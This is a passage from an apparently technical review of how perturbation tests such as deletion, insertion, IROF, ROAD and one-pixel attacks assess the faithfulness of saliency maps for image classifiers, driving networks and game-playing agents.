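| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If either track wall is enough to show the bend, restoring one wall restores the answer, so only deletion can detect that the heatmap has neglected the other wall. If the network needs both walls, removing one destroys the answer, so only insertion can detect this mistake. It therefore makes sense to report both scores. The table also shows that a perfect ranking gets different scores for the two functions, so the scores depend on how much redundant evidence an image contains as well as how good the heatmap is.

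### Larger pieces and a different yardstick

Small regions still leave much of the evidence in place, because a patch of fur looks like the fur around it. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, remove whole segments instead (the name stands for iterative removal of features). A standard algorithm divides the image into superpixels, and each segment gets the average score of its pixels in the heatmap. The test replaces the segments with the mean colour of the dataset, starting with the highest average. After each step, the class score is divided by its original value, and IROF is the area over the resulting curve, averaged over all images:

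$$\text{IROF} = \left\langle \text{area over } \frac{f\big(x^{(k)}\big)}{f\big(x^{(0)}\big)} \text{ for } k = 0, 1, \dots, L \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ segments. Dividing by the original score makes every curve start at 1, which removes the ceiling problem.

Rieger and Hansen then compared how confidently each test could distinguish a heatmap from random guessing. They removed the 10% of each of forty images that a plain gradient map ranked highest, removed 10% at random, and calculated the probability of a difference this large if the map were no better than chance. The probability was 0.0000036 for IROF, 0.0087 for Samek's regions and 0.043 for single pixels set to the mean. IROF's large advantage depended on using the mean colour as the replacement value. With black instead, IROF gave 0.12, the weakest result of the five tests in their table, and single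 pixels gave 0.062. They write that all five results are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two results with black are above it.

The study's second baseline is an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. On a network that classified skin diseases, random order scored 19.2 and the edge detector 30.3. Plain gradient maps scored 25.7, and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored 29.2. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the outputs of a late convolutional layer, scored 35.2. The gradient maps would have looked informative if compared only with random order, but the edge detector found more important segments than they did.

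Most tests plot the number of pixels removed or restored on the horizontal axis, but Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, used a rough estimate of how much information the image contains. A few pixels along an edge can make a cat recognisable, while the same number in the middle of its fur may not, so counting pixels penalises heatmaps that highlight whole areas. To produce their performance information curves, they start from a blurred image and sharpen the regions that the heatmap ranks highest. At each stage, they estimate the information from the size of the compressed file relative to the original. They plot this against either the network's accuracy or its softmax output as a proportion of the original output.

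The group introduced the curves together with a new attribution method, also called XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over segments. XRAI came first in three of the four comparisons and Grad-CAM in the other. On one network, the areas under the softmax curve were 0.749 for XRAI, 0.760 for Grad-CAM, 0.515 for integrated gradients with a black baseline and 0.445 for random order. Kapishnikov and colleagues support the measure by noting that its rankings agree with visual impressions and with object-localization tests. This is a weak check, because tests like theirs are needed precisely because a heatmap can look right or cover the object without being faithful.

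### How far the tests agree

If all these tests measured faithfulness, they should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. Vandersmissen and Oramas checked this for eight methods on ImageNet photographs in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (2024). They compared the rankings using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

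Versions of the same test agreed well. Changing the replacement value, or removing 9 × 9 regions instead of single pixels, gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between versions of deletion and 0.78 to 0.95 between versions of insertion. Different tests were another matter. These are the average scores for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
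|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 |
| Sliding square | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |

AdaSISE is a variant of RISE that uses the network's filter outputs as masks. TAME trains an extra attention layer to produce heatmaps, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. ROAD (remove and debias) is a form of deletion that replaces the removed pixels with estimates from neighbouring pixels.

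The four methods that score best on insertion score worst on deletion. When the methods are ranked from best to worst on each test, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.62. Eight methods are too few to give that number much weight, but someone could show that integrated gradients beat RISE, or the opposite, by choosing the test.

Vandersmissen and Oramas suspected that the texture of the heatmaps was responsible. RISE and Grad-CAM produce broad smooth areas, while gradient methods produce scattered points. They blurred the gradient maps, which adds no information about the network, and tested them again. SmoothGrad's insertion score rose from 0.387 to 0.565, moving it from last place to sixth. Its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.101 to 0.109, and the deletion score of integrated gradients more than doubled, from 0.059 to 0.134. A convolutional filter responds to connected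 groups of pixels, so restoring scattered points has little effect on it. But deleting scattered points can badly disrupt a network's prediction even if the picture is still easy to recognise.

The ROAD column supports this explanation. Although ROAD is a deletion test, its ranking of the eight methods has a correlation of 0.90 with the insertion ranking and −0.33 with the plain deletion ranking. Integrated gradients fall from first place to seventh once the gaps are filled in smoothly. But ROAD is also affected by a map's texture. An isolated pixel is easy to estimate from its neighbours, so filling it in restores most of what the test removed, and a map of scattered points will do badly even if every point is well chosen.

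Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude from a separate analysis that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good heatmap. They found correlations between −0.64 and −0.72 when both scores were arranged so that higher was better. However, they calculated these across images, separately for each attribution method. Some images contain so much redundant evidence that the network recognises them from any small part. Such an image will have a good insertion score and a bad deletion score whatever the heatmap, just as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ did with a perfect ranking. The negative correlation could therefore come mostly from differences between images. In the same analysis, insertion and ROAD had correlations of −0.67 to −0.90, even though they rank the methods almost identically.

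Vandersmissen and Oramas also included the pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap's highest point falls inside a box around the object. Its results were almost unrelated to the deletion scores and only weakly related to the insertion scores. They advise against using it to judge explanations. Bach's group had made this objection using handwritten digits, and Vandersmissen and Oramas extend it to photographs.

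### Ranked deletion in 2026

Researchers still use these tests despite the disagreements. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies deletion and insertion to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and generate a written answer. The heatmap ranks all the input tokens together, both patches of the picture and pieces of text. Because the output is a passage rather than a class, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its original response, recalculated as input tokens are deleted or restored.

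Averaged over six sets of visual reasoning problems, the VTRACE method improved on earlier methods by 7.1% for insertion and 18.0% for deletion when it ranked pictures and text together. One step in VTRACE rescales the scores of image tokens according to how much masking the image lowers the probability of the response. The test measures something similar, so this step could have given VTRACE an unfair advantage, but removing it changed the results only slightly, from 0.610 to 0.602 for insertion and from 0.187 to 0.200 for deletion.

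A different problem is that the deletion test may understate how much the response depended on the picture. When the model calculates the probability of each word, its input still includes all the earlier words of the original response. If those already mention a badge or a cap, later words may remain likely after the relevant part of the picture is deleted.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use insertion and deletion scores to compare networks. They fine-tune image classifiers to rely on corresponding regions of a picture when it is flipped or rotated. For one classifier, insertion rose from 0.450 to 0.684 and deletion fell from 0.136 to 0.052, which they present as an improvement in faithfulness. But their training rewards the network for giving a high score when it sees only the selected regions and a low score when those regions are missing.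 This is nearly what insertion and deletion measure, so the improvement shows that the training changed the network as intended, not that the new heatmaps describe the new network more faithfully than the old heatmaps described the old one. The two scores also disagreed about an earlier training method in the same comparison, which improved deletion from 0.136 to 0.100 but worsened insertion from 0.450 to 0.427.

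## Changed actions and output error as measures

Any test that alters an image needs a number for how much the output changed, and different numbers can give different verdicts on the same flip. The driving study recorded two. An altered action is a case in which the flip makes the network choose a different action. Output error is the mean squared difference between the four softmax outputs before the flip, $p_k$, and after it, $p'_k$:

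$$E = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}(p'_k - p_k)^2$$

The two measures gave different sensitivity rankings for the rover's networks. Teti and colleagues found that Inception-V3 had the largest average output error of the seven networks, 0.0063 compared with 0.0013 for AlexNet, but about half as many altered actions as AlexNet, 446 per frame compared with 882.

### How close the best two actions were

A flip changes the action only if another logit ends up above that of the chosen action. How easily that happens depends on the decision margin, the gap between the logit of the chosen action $a$ and the highest of the others:

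$$m = z_a - \max_{b \neq a} z_b$$

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for forward, 1.9 for left and −1 for both right and backward, so the margin is 0.1. If a flip lowers the forward logit by 0.2, the vehicle turns left, although the probability of forward has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.45 and that of left has only risen from 0.45 to 0.50. The output error is about 0.0011.

Now suppose the logits are 6, 1, 0 and 0, so the margin is 5. A flip that lowers the forward logit by 2.0 leaves forward well ahead, and the output error is about 0.0016. A count of altered actions includes the flip in the near-tie but not this one, although this one changed the logit ten times as much.

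Output error registers both flips, but it shrinks the tenfold difference to a factor of about 1.5. The cause is the flattening effect of softmax, known as saturation. When a logit changes slightly, its probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = p_k(1 - p_k)$$

and, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out, this factor approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1. In the near-tie it is 0.25, the highest it can be. In the confident frame it is 0.011. If the flip there had lowered the forward logit by only 0.2, the output error would have been about 0.0000023, some 500 times smaller than for the same change in the near-tie. So output error also depends on how settled the decision was, only less abruptly than the action count does.

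Because output error ignores the sign of a change, raising the forward logit in the near-tie gives the same error as lowering it, although it makes the decision safer:

| Logits before | Change to the first logit | Action | Output error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, −1, −1 | −0.2 | changes | 0.0011 | 0.1 to −0.1 |
| 2.0, 1.9, −1, −1 | +0.2 | stays | 0.0011 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 6, 1, 0, 0 | −2.0 | stays | 0.0016 | 5 to 3 |
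| 12, 1, 0, 0 | −2.0 | stays | 0.00000001 | 11 to 9 |

The last column keeps following the original action after the flip, so a negative margin means that the action has changed.

### Inception-V3 against AlexNet

The study's output error seems to be an average over the 41,600 flips in a frame. If so, Inception-V3's total error per frame was about 262. The largest possible error for one flip is 0.5, when all the probability moves from one action to another, so the network's 446 altered actions could account for at most 223 of that total. At least 15% of the error must have come from flips that changed the outputs without changing the action.

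AlexNet's total error was only about 54 per frame, so its 882 altered actions had an average error of at most 0.06, which is too small for most of them to have been complete reversals. They look like small shifts of probability in frames where two actions were already close, as the margin would lead us to expect, but we can't confirm this from the published averages.

The averages also don't show how the altered actions were distributed across the 50 frames that Teti's group tested. If two actions were almost tied in two of the frames, and half the flips in each changed the network's choice, those two frames would account for 41,600 altered actions, nearly all of AlexNet's total of about 44,000. Teti et al. describe the pixels that changed AlexNet's action as lying in a confined region, which is evidence against such an extreme case, but a few frames with nearly tied actions could still account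 for most of the average.

The study also reports each network's average confidence in its chosen action, to assess how easy it was to change that action. The average was 0.91 for both Inception-V3 and AlexNet, but it is of limited help because altered actions come from the least confident frames. A network with a confidence of 0.91 in every frame has a margin of at least 2.3. A network with 0.99 in four-fifths of its frames and 0.59 in the rest has the same average, but its margin in the less confident frames can be as small as 0.36.

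Output errors are also hard to compare between networks because some networks produce larger logits than others. Dividing every logit by 2 never changes an action, but it would cut the error in the near-tie from 0.0011 to 0.0002 and raise the error in the confident frame from 0.0016 to 0.011. Two networks that always chose the same actions could therefore have quite different output errors, and differences in logit size may explain part of Inception-V3's lead.

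A number that divides the logits in this way is called a temperature. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, use temperatures to correct probabilities that don't match how often a classifier is right. They found that this mismatch becomes systematic on the altered images that explanation methods rely on. Their method, ReCalX, groups altered images by the fraction of the input changed and fits a separate temperature to each group. The correction preserves the order of the outputs for each image, so it doesn't affect counts of changed actions, but it can considerably change the drops in confidence.

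### Separate maps for actions and prospects

Researchers who study game-playing agents, which are networks that learn by trial and error to earn points, have had to be more careful about which output they measure. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) have two kinds of output. The actor gives a logit for each possible action, and these logits determine the policy, which is the probability of each action. The critic gives one number, the value, which estimates the points still to come.

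Greydanus's group blurred small areas of the screen. For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$ of the frame $I_t$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame and $M(i,j)$ is a soft round mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch. Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. Each patch then gets two scores:

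$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u - \pi'_u \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of the actor's logits, $V$ is the value, and the dash marks the outputs after blurring. Greydanus and his co-authors chose logits because softmax outputs gave less sharp maps, as expected from saturation. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 pixel frame needed 256 blurred copies.

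The two maps often highlighted different things, so a single map of "importance" would have mixed up what affects the next move with what affects the agent's prospects. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was lining up a shot, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien as the agent fired, just before it scored. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The critic's map began to highlight the far left of the wall shortly before the tunnelling and kept highlighting it for about 70 frames.

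In Pong, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploited a predictable opponent. That may be right, but they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had an LSTM layer that carried information from earlier frames, so it may have had the ball's path in memory. They acknowledge that memory matters. In a preliminary test, they shrank the memory values by 1% and found the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle.

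They also tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's choice. Control agents got random hints. The two kinds of agent were indistinguishable in play, but their maps clearly differed in all three games, and the hints stood out for the agents that could use them. Thirty-one students then watched a pair of agents play Breakout. Without maps, 48% thought the agent that used the hints had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the control. With maps, the figures were 26% and 58%. The maps can evidently expose a strong planted cue, but that is easier than predicting what an agent will do when the game changes.

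Because $S_\pi$ is computed from logits, it can be large even when the policy doesn't change. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the policy unchanged. If blurring a patch lowers each of the four logits by 3, the patch scores 18 despite having no effect on the policy. The flip in the near-tie, which changed the action, would score 0.02.

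*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) attacks gradient-based heatmaps by altering a classifier to add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect the softmax outputs. Grad-CAM maps made from the altered logits were much the same whatever class the network had chosen, while maps made from the softmax outputs were unaffected.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports tracing explanations back from the softmax output. This removes any shift common to all the logits but brings back saturation. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) instead proposes maps that explain why a network favours one class over a particular competitor. Subtracting the competitor's logit cancels any shift the two logits share, and the difference doesn't saturate. When the competitor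 is the runner-up, this difference is the decision margin.

### Explaining one chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) starts with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it worsens White's prospects whichever move White makes. A map based on the change in value therefore marks the white queen as important, as does a 2018 measure from Iyer and colleagues that uses the drop in the chosen move's expected return.

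Puri's group wanted to isolate what affects the chosen action $\hat{a}$ in particular. Their method is called SARFA, for specific and relevant feature attribution. It uses $Q(s,a)$, the return that the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$, and turns these values into shares with a softmax:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

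where $s'$ is the state after the change. Removing the white queen lowers every $Q$ by roughly the same amount, so $\Delta p$ is close to 0.

Next, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the others, and measures how much their shares have changed relative to one another. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The score combines the two parts:

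$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is low if either is low. A piece scores highly only if removing it weakens the preference for the chosen move without changing the balance among the other moves.

The role of $K$ is debatable. In the same position, removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive, so SARFA gives the pawn a lower score. This lower score makes sense if we want to know why the bishop's move to b6 is good, but the pawn is part of the answer if we want to know why Stockfish preferred b6 to b4. SARFA discounts some changes that can alter the action by improving an alternative.

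The softmax in $\Delta p$ also saturates. If we treat the logits in the earlier examples as $Q$-values, SARFA scores the flip in the near-tie 0.09 and the flip in the confident frame 0.13. If the first value starts at 12 instead, the same two-point drop scores 0.0004. Multiplying all the $Q$-values of an agent that always picks the highest $Q$ by ten would therefore change its SARFA maps but not how it plays.

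To find out whether the maps were useful, Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty fairly strong players. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps made by Greydanus's method and 25% with maps made by Iyer's. (The accompanying text describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than none, which is inconsistent with these figures.) On another 100 puzzles, SARFA's scores matched three experts' choices of the important pieces with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results are good for a teaching aid but are weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a faithful map need not agree with human judgement.

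Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared the methods without relying on human opinion. They replaced the weights in the agents' output layer with random ones, which should change a faithful map a great deal. Maps made by Greydanus's method changed relatively little. Covering patches with black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of summing over all actions made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. The problem was therefore how the method measured change, not how it altered the screen.

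They then ran an insertion test twice, once recording the chosen action's $Q$-value and once recording its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. In Pac-Man, with black as the replacement value, SARFA scored 1.70 for advantage and plain occlusion scored 1.23. For the $Q$-value, SARFA scored 0.83 and occlusion scored 3.08. The pattern was the same in Frostbite, but in Breakout the best scores on both measures came from a third method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the screen.

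The score display on the screen illustrates the difference between the two outputs. It shows how well the game is going but gives little information about which way to move. Most of the methods regularly highlighted it, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined did.

### Flip rates beside confidence drops

Some recent work on classifiers and detectors reports both how often the decision changed and how far the confidence fell. The harbour-seal study by Zhou and colleagues shows why this is worth doing. Besides masking and blurring the seals, they replaced them with noise, and they worked out the drop in confidence separately for the detections that survived:

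| Alteration | Detections lost | Average drop, all | Average drop, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 97% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Noise | 80% | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Blur | 21% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Blurring reduced the detector's confidence by 0.27 on average, but about four-fifths of that drop came from detections that disappeared, assuming they began near full confidence. The detections that remained barely weakened. Noise, by contrast, considerably weakened even the detections it didn't remove. The figure of 0.10 for masking means little because only about two detections survived. Zhou's group also warn that the detector may be poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence may not match its error rate.

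*Learn to Rank* (2026) measures a classifier's accuracy as highly ranked regions are removed. It also masks the regions that the heatmap ranks low, and reports the average drop in the classifier's score and the percentage of images in which the classifier becomes more confident. An average drop can hide these increases because they offset decreases in other images, and a squared error would count them as damage.

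*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) lists the choice between measuring confidence in the predicted class and in the true class as one of the decisions that can affect tests of heatmaps. The study used a network that sorts breast scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the two classes differ for the other 43%. A deletion that corrects a wrong answer lowers the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted and raises its confidence in the true class.

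Poolpol and colleagues also compared heatmaps for a single class with versions averaged over all three classes. The single-class Grad-CAM maps had an area under the deletion curve of 0.336, where lower is better and random order gave 0.512. The averaged maps scored 0.475, much closer to random. They also used absolute gradients, so averaging may not be the only cause. Even so, the driving study's maps could have a similar problem, because they add up squared changes over four actions.

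With a language model, the output is a probability for every word or word fragment in a large vocabulary, so researchers sometimes compare the whole distribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use the Hellinger distance:

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

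The square roots give more weight to changes in small probabilities. In the rover examples, the distance is 0.035 for the near-tie and 0.126 for the confident frame, so it preserves more of the tenfold difference than output error does. But the distance eventually saturates, and it doesn't show whether the preferred output changed.

Earlier tests used each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping that word. Huang and Chan also found that some attribution methods did well on these tests because their scores were higher on average. They therefore rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For images, the equivalent is to compare only changes that cover the same area.

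### What to record for each flip

The simplest precaution is to save the logits before and after every flip, because anyone can compute all the other measures from them later. For a rover frame, this means saving about 166,000 numbers, slightly more than the frame itself contains. If only the softmax outputs are available, the gap between two logits can still be calculated as $z_a - z_b = \ln(p_a/p_b)$, unless rounding has turned one of the probabilities into 0.

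A report should then give the margin before the flip and the signed change in it. Dividing the fall in the margin by the original margin gives the share of the margin that the flip removed. In the examples where the forward logit fell, that share is 200% for the near-tie, 40% for the confident frame and 18% when the first logit starts at 12. A share above 100% means the action changed. Adding a constant to all the logits or applying the same temperature before and after the flip doesn't affect the share, so it is safer than output error for comparing networks. The share becomes very large when the original margin is close to 0, so the report should give the margin beside it.

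Altered actions are still worth counting because the action moves the rover. But the count should be reported along with how the changes are spread across frames and what the old and new actions were. Changing "forward" to "left" just before a left-hand bend may only make the rover turn a moment early, while changing "forward" to "right" could send it into the wall.

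## Networks that react to almost any change

An occlusion map is based on the assumption that if changing a pixel changes the output, the network was using the information at that pixel. This assumption fails if the network is fragile, meaning its output tends to shift under small changes that remove nothing relevant to the task. Flipping almost any pixel can then have a large effect, so the map shows where the network is easily disturbed.

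### One changed pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested how far this fragility goes. They ran an automated search for a single pixel whose change would alter a classifier's label. Three of their convolutional networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 × 32 pixels, so one pixel is about 0.1% of the picture. They used both the original dataset, from which they took only images that the networks classified correctly, and a version from the competition site Kaggle that includes rotated and blurred images and some with a few bad pixels.

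| Network | Kaggle version, search | Kaggle version, 100 random changes | Original version, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

Each figure is the share of images for which at least one change altered the label. The rates are lower on the original version, partly because the networks are more confident on clean images, according to Su's group. We would expect this from the decision margin. The group also tested AlexNet on 150 ImageNet photographs of 227 × 227 pixels, and the search found a change that altered the label for 16% of them.

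The random changes are the most relevant to pixel-flipping, because an occlusion map is made by changing every position without searching for the worst one. For nearly half the Kaggle images, setting one random pixel to a random colour changed the all-convolutional network's answer in at least one of 100 tries. A person would still recognise the picture after any of these changes, so they probably didn't remove the information that identified the object. But Su and colleagues report no random baseline for the clean images, where the rates would probably be lower.

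The search could often change a label from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to car. A sensible new label may simply be the class that already scored second, so it doesn't prove that the flip removed the evidence separating the two classes. Bach's threes do support that conclusion, because they became eights as the missing strokes appeared. When one changed pixel turns a cat into a dog, the cat is still there in full. In one extreme case, single-pixel changes could turn a photograph of a dog into each of the other nine classes, with the network almost fully confident every time.

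These networks are old, and there is little evidence about how current ones respond to single pixels. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published up to February 2026. Nearly all tested convolutional networks, mostly on small images. Almost none gave standardised figures for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them through attention layers. Morshed's group call this a gap in the literature and warn against taking it as a sign that newer networks are more or less robust.

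The few recent results are mixed. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), a vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 images with about 97.2% accuracy after an attack changed a single input value. When the attack changed an average of 2.8 values, accuracy was between 92% and 94%. But the network's input had 150,528 values, about fifty times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so each value was a much smaller part of the picture than one of Su's pixels. The attack could also change a value by at most a quarter of its range, while Su's could give a pixel any colour. When a different attack made small changes to every value, the same transformer's accuracy fell to between 13% and 23%.

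*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that a standard ResNet-50's accuracy falls to between 15% and 20% when the stronger searches can change up to 20 pixels. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that transformers have no built-in protection against the broader kind of attack either. It traces early claims of their robustness to comparisons between large, heavily trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks.

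So current vision models can still be fragile, but these are worst-case results. They don't show how often an ordinary flip, chosen without a search, changes a current model's output. Anyone making an occlusion map has to measure that on the network they are testing.

### Attention or vulnerability

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) marks in red every pixel of a handwritten digit that can alter a network's answer when changed on its own. A picture of a 2 had one such pixel out of 784, and a picture of a 7 had 47. The paper presents the red pixels as places where the network is open to attack. They do not plausibly show what the network attended to, because that would mean it recognised the 2 by attending to a single pixel.

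A map of altered actions in a rover frame would record the same thing as the red pixels. Teti and colleagues loosely based the driving study's method on Su's experiment, but they interpreted the results as attention. They also suggest that the convolutional networks' reliance on local patterns makes them less robust to adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes that cause mistakes. Their measurements can't distinguish attention from vulnerability to such attacks.

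A defender of the attention reading could reply that fragility is a real form of dependence. The network computes a function of its input, and if changing a pixel changes the function's value, the function depends on that pixel, whether or not a person would find it relevant. This reply is correct, at least as a defense of the claim that the output is sensitive to the pixel. Sometimes sensitivity is what matters. If a rover's camera develops a dead pixel, its owner will want to know whether the fault can change the steering, whatever the reason.

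But the reply doesn't show that the network uses task information at that pixel. Suppose a network's score for "forward" is

$$f = 0.01\,n - 0.5\,d$$

where $n$ is the number of dark pixels visible along the foot of the track wall, out of 100, and $d$ is 1 if the frame contains an isolated white dot and 0 if it doesn't. In the original frame, $n = 100$ and $d = 0$, so $f = 1$. Turning one of the wall pixels white lowers the score by 0.51. Of this, 0.01 comes from the missing piece of wall and 0.50 from the new dot. Turning a dark pixel anywhere else white lowers the score by 0.50.

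The occlusion map would give nearly the same score to every dark pixel in the frame, although the original output came entirely from the wall. Each score correctly measures sensitivity, but the dot term contributed nothing to the original decision because the original frame had no dot.

### When neighbouring pixels also work

If fragility were scattered at random over single pixels, we could recognise it by its speckled appearance. Vargas and Su (2020), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, found that it is more clustered than that. They searched for one-pixel changes to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded for 2,934 with LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and for 1,638 with a ResNet. They then made the same colour change at a different position in each of those images:

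| Position of the change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight adjacent pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

A change that altered the network's decision at one pixel was seven to ten times as likely to alter it at an adjacent pixel as at a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in certain receptive fields rather than in individual pixels. A convolutional filter is the same at every position, so moving a change by one pixel shifts the filter's response by one place but leaves it otherwise much the same. Later pooling may remove even that shift.

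The similar rates for LeNet and the ResNet support this explanation, but two networks are limited evidence. The change failed about two-thirds of the time when it was moved, so its exact position still mattered.

A compact bright patch in a pixel-level map is not evidence that the network uses that region. A network that uses the wall will produce a patch there because neighbouring pixels show parts of the same wall, but a fragile network can produce a similar patch because neighbouring pixels feed the same filters. The map's finest detail is also weak evidence, since a bright pixel beside a dim one may reflect only how the flip lined up with a filter.

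Vargas and Su also compared the ResNet's internal filter outputs before and after each change. A one-pixel change often spread until it affected a large part of the last convolutional layer. In one image, a failed change spread about as strongly as a successful one but lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over many images, the size of the internal disturbance was almost the same for successful and failed changes, so we can't use it to identify which flips matter.

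They end by suggesting, without testing it, that an adversarial pixel may work by drawing the network's response away from the object. If they are right, some bright pixels on a flip map would mark places where a change diverts the response, rather than places that supported the original decision.

### Lost information and disturbance

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much of a network's loss comes from missing information and how much from the alteration itself. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and replaced pixels, in ranked order, with a strongly blurred version of the image.

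Let $F$ be the accuracy lost when they delete the highest-ranked pixels first, added up over the deletion curve, and let $U$ be the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. They split each into a part due to lost information, with subscript $I$, and a part due to the disturbance, with subscript $A$:

$$F = F_I + F_A, \qquad U = U_I + U_A$$

Only $F$ and $U$ are measurable. To separate the parts, Brocki and Chung repeated the deletions with heatmaps that belonged to other, randomly chosen images. They also shifted these heatmaps by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, because ImageNet objects tend to be in the middle. A mismatched heatmap contains no useful information about the image in hand, so deleting its top pixels should remove about as much relevant information as deleting its bottom ones. Any difference between the two losses, $F^s - U^s$, should then come from the disturbance:

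$$F^s - U^s \approx F_A - U_A$$

Since $U_A$ can't be larger than $U$, this gives an upper limit on the disturbance:

$$F_A \le U + F^s - U^s$$

The information loss $F_I$ must lie between $F$ minus this limit and $F$ itself. In practice, they made the limit tighter by taking the lowest-first losses from the method with the smallest $U$. Dividing their results for the first 20% of pixels by 0.2 gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

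| Ranking | Average loss | Most that disturbance could explain |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 30.0 | 1.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.0 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradients | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| Random order | 10.5 | 4.0 |

On these figures, disturbance accounts for at most 3% of the loss for SmoothGrad, but it could account for over a third when pixels are flipped in random order. Brocki and Chung conclude that the errors are small enough to rank the methods meaningfully.

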